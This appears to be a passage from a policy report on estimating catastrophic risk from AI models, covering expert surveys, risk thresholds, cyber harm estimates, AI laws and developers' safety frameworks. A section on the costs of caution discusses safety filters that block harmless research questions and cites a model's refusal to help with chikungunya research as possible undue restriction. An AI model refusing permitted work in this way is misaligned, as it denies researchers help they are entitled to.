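The forecast period of one older survey has ended. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, asked experts how likely attacks with weapons of mass destruction were over the next five and ten years, and published the results as *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). According to AFP's *Survey Of Weapons Experts Finds Sharp Rise In Chance Of Nuclear Attack* (2005), 85 specialists took part.

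| Type of attack | Average estimate for the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 29% |
| Radiological | 40% |
| Biological | 33% |
| Chemical | 31% |

Digges (2005) reported a combined chance of 70% over the decade, which Fox News explained came from compounding the separate answers. That calculation requires an assumption about how the attacks are related. If they are independent, these four averages give an 80% chance of at least one attack. If the less likely attacks happen only in decades that also have a radiological one, the chance is 40%. Saeri and colleagues warn about the same problem. Their experts gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but this does not mean that one of these catastrophes will probably happen, because the risks are likely to be linked.

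The decade passed without a nuclear attack or a major radiological or biological one. But in August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, so the combined forecast came true if a chemical attack in a civil war counts.

None of the three attacks happened, which is some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. If the risks were independent, the experts' average estimates implied a 29% chance of that outcome. A sceptic who put each risk at 1% would have given it a 97% chance. The record therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of 3.4, or by only 1.6 if the three risks were closely linked. The experts' average for a nuclear attack within five years was 16.4%, according to CBS News, so they thought there was an 84% chance that none would happen. Five years without a nuclear attack were therefore consistent with their forecast, although Arms Control Wonk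 (2009) joked in December 2009 that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year forecasts to hold up.

The choice of average mattered here too. The median answer for a nuclear attack within five years was 10%, according to Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005), so a minority with high estimates raised the average by more than half. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) also found an unusually large number of answers between 50% and 59%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, and a few such answers can raise the average for a rare event considerably.

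Later writers did not always quote the percentages with the right question. The Acronym Institute's summary refers to an attack "somewhere in the world", but a 2005 paper quoted by Johns Hopkins APL gives the same percentages as the chance of an attack on the United States, and offers them as an input for weighing the costs and benefits of defence. Anyone who used them that way would have overstated the benefits, because the United States is only one possible target.

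### Many narrow questions or one broad one

LEAP and Lugar asked people directly to estimate the chance of a disaster. For its cyber models, SaferAI asked experts about each stage of an attack and combined their answers with a formula. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, challenged this approach in a public exchange with SaferAI. He suspected that SaferAI would get a better estimate by telling cybersecurity experts what a model can do and asking how much damage it would cause in a year.

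His main reason was that a formula leaves out how people react. If a new kind of attack is profitable, many more criminals will try it. If companies lose too much money, they will improve their defences, and governments may step in. The easiest targets also run out. An expert estimating total damage can allow for all of this, but an expert estimating one stage of an attack cannot. Experts may also know much more about a model than its scores on two benchmarks.

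SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. It cited a standard textbook as evidence that breaking a question into parts produces better estimates, but admitted that the studies the textbook draws on, from 1988 to 1996, are old and may not apply to AI. It also worried that experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario.

Roger disputed that easy agreement is an advantage. If experts agree about every stage but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages combine. SaferAI's formula then replaces that disagreement with a single answer, so the result looks more certain than the experts are. SaferAI replied that some disagreement about totals comes from misunderstanding the question, and that narrow questions help remove it. Both can be right, since disagreement about a total can include real uncertainty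 as well as confusion.

Narrow questions have one clear advantage in that they show where the risk comes from. A developer that learns only that a model might add $2 billion of damage a year can't tell whether to work on phishing or on software flaws. Roger accepted that written reasoning and explicit models are useful for checking experts' work, but he objected to letting the formula determine the final estimate.

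SaferAI conceded that its models are static, and called this probably their biggest drawback. It could add links between the factors, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link. It would like to ask both broad and narrow questions and use the broad answers to correct the narrow ones, but had not had the time or money.

The survey on computer worms and the review of Righetti's model each used both kinds of question, but neither can show which kind is more accurate, because nobody knows the right answers. With either kind, somebody still has to judge how likely the rarest events are and how much harm they would do.

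### An experiment that could settle it

To find out which method is better, researchers would need questions that can be answered soon. They might choose 40 combinations of country, industry and type of cybercrime, and use each method to forecast the losses reported in each combination over the next year. A single national total would not be enough, because one method could come out ahead through a lucky guess.

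They would then randomly assign cybersecurity experts to three groups, all with the same briefing and the same amount of time. The first group would estimate each loss directly. The second would answer narrow questions, and a formula fixed in advance would combine their answers. The third would answer the narrow questions, see the formula's result, and be free to change it. If the third group did best, the model would have been useful as an aid to thought but not as a replacement for it, which is roughly what Roger expects.

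Each method would produce 90% intervals, and a good one should capture about 36 of the 40 losses. If a method captured only 28, its intervals would almost certainly be too narrow, since a sound method would capture so few less than once in 1,000 tries. This assumes the 40 losses are independent. A bad year for ransomware would raise many of them together, so the researchers would probably need to repeat the test over several years. They should also score the width of the intervals, because a method could capture every loss by making its intervals very wide.

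Testing estimates of the rarest losses would take many more questions. Suppose each method estimates the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. Over 1,000 such questions, about ten losses would exceed the estimates if the method were sound, and about 30 would if it understated the risk by a factor of three. Researchers could create that many questions from old insurance and fraud records by removing the names and dates and showing experts only the early years.

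Such records could show whether experts or formulas are better at judging a 1% chance of an unusually large loss. Righetti's baseline, combined with the Pareto curve and a limit of a billion deaths, gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 a year for an engineered epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. No set of fraud records is long enough to test a method on probabilities that small.

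## Where caution should enter: the estimate, the threshold or the law

If nobody can test an estimate of the rarest attacks, whoever uses it has to leave some room for error. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $1 billion a year of expected harm from an AI model and wants a fivefold margin, and the analyst's best estimate is $270 million. The regulator can have the analyst multiply the estimate by five, to $1.35 billion, or can keep the estimate and divide the limit by five, to $200 million, and the model exceeds the limit either way.

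If the margin is built into the estimate, anyone else who uses the $1.35 billion may unknowingly add a second one. A margin in the limit leaves the estimate usable for other purposes. The regulator can also vary that margin with the decision. For example, it could require a tenfold margin before a developer publishes a model's weights, which nobody can undo, and a twofold margin for a trial with a few customers. The model in the example would qualify for the trial but not for publication of its weights.

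A fixed margin is the same for a careful estimate and a wild guess. The regulator could instead require the 95th percentile of the analyst's distribution to be below the limit, so that a more uncertain estimate needs a lower central value to pass. The analyst still reports what they believe, because the caution is in the rule.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how a developer could use such a limit, which they call a risk threshold, to cap the likelihood and severity of harm. The developer first decides how much risk it will accept. It then uses a risk model to work out which abilities would take it past that point, and sets its capability thresholds there. It decides whether to release a model mainly by testing for those abilities.

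In the first section's example, with 20 attempts a year and $5 billion of damage per success, each extra percentage point on the chance of success adds $1 billion a year in expected damage. A developer willing to add at most $1 billion a year can let its model raise the chance from 1% to 2%, or only to 1.2% if it wants a fivefold safety margin. It then has to find the test score that corresponds to such a small increase, but the laboratory trial of 153 novices would probably have missed even a doubling of the chance of success.

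Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to "inform, but not determine" decisions until the estimates become more reliable. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for deeper tests, but it would not automatically have to stop. Koessler and colleagues would put the margin of safety in the threshold, and make it larger for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse.

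They also think companies have been too strict in setting capability thresholds, because companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to a disaster and pay little attention to how likely that is. A limit on harm would correct this and let a company compare cyber and biological risks in the same unit.

Someone still has to choose the limit. Regulators usually copy limits from other industries, but Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Someone also has to decide whether the limit applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. American regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI developer that kept the same limit for each danger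 but divided its risks into more categories could let the total risk grow without breaking any limit.

British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the usual British rule requires an operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics say that phrase is vague and encourages harmful risk aversion, but the rule at least requires the operator to weigh costs.

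The weakness in Koessler and colleagues' advice is the discretion it leaves companies. They accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that an estimate indicates is too lax, because the capability is very useful or the estimate looks unreliable. Both reasons may be sound, but a company under pressure to release a model would also find them easy to give.

### A dollar figure for one model

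In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate companies' differing thresholds into expected harm. For cyberattacks, their calculation amounts to

*added harm = exposure × total over all attack types of (extra attempts × chance of success × damage per success)*

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides this total among ten types of attack. Phishing, for instance, accounts for $80 billion, from 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. The calculation assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. Across all ten types, the model would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone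 could use it through the developer's servers.

Exposure is a multiplier for how widely the developer releases the model, with open access through its servers set at 1.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 2 | $136 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $68 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39 billion |
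| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what open access allows. In the table, a release to vetted customers easily achieves this, but only because Anterola and colleagues assumed that vetting works very well. If their multipliers for vetted customers were a little over three times as high, the total would exceed $1 billion. They say that the multipliers are their own guesses and should serve as targets for auditors.

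The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to a single incident. Almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from many smaller crimes, so a model could exceed $1 billion a year without ever causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

### Cautious in which direction?

Anterola and colleagues describe their model as conservative about the number of attacks, meaning that the number may be too low, whereas an engineer's conservative estimate of risk would err high. AI agents working at machine speed could launch far more attacks than people can. They say the model is not conservative about success rates, because it already assumes that AI-assisted attempts succeed more often. Based on their inputs, this assumption accounts for about $12 billion of the total.

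But they apply the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If criminals who were already active also used the model and improved by the same amount, the added harm would rise by about $96 billion, to $164 billion.

They also assume that AI does nothing for defenders, which biases the estimate upwards. Here they use "conservatism" in the engineer's sense. They calculate that if better defences cancelled all the harm AI adds through everyday crimes such as phishing, $18 billion would remain. Yet AI defences could also reduce the $260 billion that those crimes already cost. A cut of 26% would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Nobody has measured AI's effect on either attackers or defenders, so a reader can't tell whether the total is too high, too low or about right.

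The total also hardly depends on the ability that Anterola and colleagues want developers to watch. They propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten trials and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while the earlier models in their comparison never did. By their formula, however, a model that fails every trial still adds about $50 billion a year, so a $1 billion limit would bar much weaker models from open release. Anterola and colleagues say their threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it marks the point where models began to complete the attack in some trials. The estimate informs the threshold only slightly.

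To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, one proposed rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't work with the chosen interval, because its lower end is above zero after any success. One success in ten trials puts it at 0.25%. The opposite mistake, failing to trigger the safeguards when they are needed, is also likely. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten trials in 35% of cases, and a tester would need 29 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

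### No number for biology

Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate the harm from biological attacks. They object that nobody has observed any of the three quantities in the formula. Sophisticated attacks are almost unknown, no one has seen an attacker complete every stage, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses, but they have no record of attacks to correct them against. Righetti published numbers despite the same gaps.

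They do describe the rule they would use if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chances at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The rule would require safeguards if the 90th percentile of the resulting uplift exceeded a threshold set in advance, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success. The improvement would have to come in the practical stages that now hold attackers back. Help with reading and planning wouldn't count, because models are already very good at both.

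A rule of this kind builds in caution through the choice of percentile. For the three core tasks in the laboratory trial, the 90th percentile of AI's estimated effect is just under a doubling, if the uncertainty is roughly lognormal. A smaller trial with the same central result would have had a wider interval, which could have put the 90th percentile above a doubling. A developer under such a rule would therefore have a reason to pay for better trials. This is only an illustration, because the laboratory tasks cover only part of an attack.

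### What the law asks for

Developers can meet some of their duties under the European Union's AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, signatories promise to describe and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, including a series of risk tiers. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and decide whether to develop, sell or use a model based on whether its risks meet the criteria.

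The code includes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. In practice, the principle is applied to the search for risks, where signatories should allow for how fast AI is improving and spreading. Another principle calls for effort in proportion to the risk. Signatories may express their forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier as probability distributions, but the code doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. They must set measurable tiers in advance, so they can't quietly relax them just before a release, but they can still set them loosely at the start.

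California's SB 53 requires less. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing this one. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, as CalMatters notes, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but sets no figure for either word. In the first section's example, the frequent attacks had an 18% yearly chance of at least one loss above $1 billion, and the trillion-dollar event had a 0.1% chance. The first risk sounds material, but lawyers could dispute whether the second is.

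New York's RAISE Act uses similar measures of death and damage. When the act was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum described its liability standard as narrower than California's because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, even the 1% yearly chance of an epidemic in Righetti's main scenario would be far too low to meet that standard.

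None of these three sets of rules specifies a maximum allowed probability of catastrophe. They require developers to have a process and follow it. In California, a developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments vague.

### What developers have promised

The promises are vague about risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine scored lower.

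xAI came closest to a number when it defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI has its own definition of severe harm. But neither they nor any of the others stated how likely such harm would have to be before they considered it unacceptable. The companies were no more exact about safeguards. None promised, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's refusals would succeed.

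The scores deserve some scepticism. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which builds numerical risk models, and companies score higher on their criteria for doing the same. They also scored what companies had written down, and a company may be more careful than its documents suggest. But any reader can check whether a framework contains a probability.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The table compares it with two others, as Anterola and colleagues quote them.

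| Company and date of policy | Lower threshold for biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
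| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |

Google DeepMind's thresholds look most like limits on risk, because they refer to expected harm. Applying them would require multiplying a probability by an amount of damage, but the company's wording includes neither.

Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists which biology results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer must instead make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. This is close to a safety case, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly". In April 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower biology threshold. It also said that many models already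 met the higher threshold if the wording was read literally, and that it would probably revise the text.

That month, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber and added safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but it triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy because an earlier revision had dropped cyber. Anthropic still released no version to the public without strong cyber safeguards, though no published rule required them.

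### What too much caution costs

Safeguards stop useful work as well as attacks. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day, ten of them from would-be attackers, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it blocks about 10,000 harmless questions and nine or ten dangerous ones. If each wrongly blocked question wastes an hour of a researcher's time, worth $50, the filter costs about $180 million a year. That is far less than the $100 billion a year at which Righetti values the extra deaths in his main scenario.

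Making a filter stricter can cost much more for each additional dangerous question it stops. If a stricter filter catches 99% of the dangerous questions but blocks 5% of the harmless ones, researchers lose another $730 million a year and the filter stops about 146 more dangerous questions, at a cost of $5 million each. That may be worth paying if one answer could determine whether an attack succeeds, but it may be wasted if the attacker can rephrase the question. The calculation also leaves out any vaccine or treatment delayed because the research stopped. The European code reflects this concern in asking developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Anthropic's refusal to help with chikungunya research may be an example of undue restriction.

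Caution inside an estimate can also direct money to the wrong risks, as Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued about American health and safety regulation in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). Pessimistic assumptions inflate poorly understood risks more than well-understood ones, so officials who rank risks by the inflated figures will neglect dangers they know to be serious. Suppose one hazard kills 50 people every year, and another has a 10% chance of killing 200 a year and a 90% chance of killing nobody, an average of 20. An official who can afford to remove only one hazard, and who compares their 95th percentiles, will remove the second because 200 is more than 50. On average, 30 more people will die each year than if the official had compared the averages.

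The official could still have a good reason to remove the uncertain hazard, such as a fear that its harm would be irreversible, but the inflated figures would hide that reason.

### Who makes the estimate

All this assumes that the person making the estimate wants to get it right. A developer that stands to earn billions from a release has an interest in a low number, and there are many places in a risk model to lower it. If the model multiplies six inputs and an analyst sets each a third lower than the evidence suggests, the estimate will be about 11 times too low. Each input would look reasonable on its own because the intervals are so wide, but the combined error would more than cancel a tenfold margin in the threshold.

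Ordering the developer to use pessimistic inputs is no cure, because the developer would also decide what counts as pessimistic.

Koessler and colleagues recognise that risk thresholds strengthen the temptation to adjust the estimate, because a company that has fixed its limit in advance can't easily change what it considers acceptable. They suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require more outside assessors, and that separate assessors handle separate stages of an attack. An assessor who sees only one stage has less idea what answer would suit the company. But nobody in this arrangement is well placed to notice that the stages depend on one another, which can change the total estimate by a large factor.

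Stelling and colleagues found that companies had few such checks. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors, and none contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Developers can also reach a low risk estimate through their choice of baseline. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them take rivals' models into account when deciding how much protection was enough. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and releasing one or both would add the same $10 billion of expected harm a year. If each is about to release its model, each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing to the harm the other will cause. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead all companies to behave recklessly. A regulator could prevent this by fixing one baseline for everyone, such as a world without either model.

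A regulator can also supply some of the inputs better than a company can. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments hold the intelligence on how many people want to carry out an attack, what resources they have and which targets are weak. If a government agency estimated the number of attackers and the likely damage, and outside testers measured the uplift, a company could skew far fewer of the inputs.
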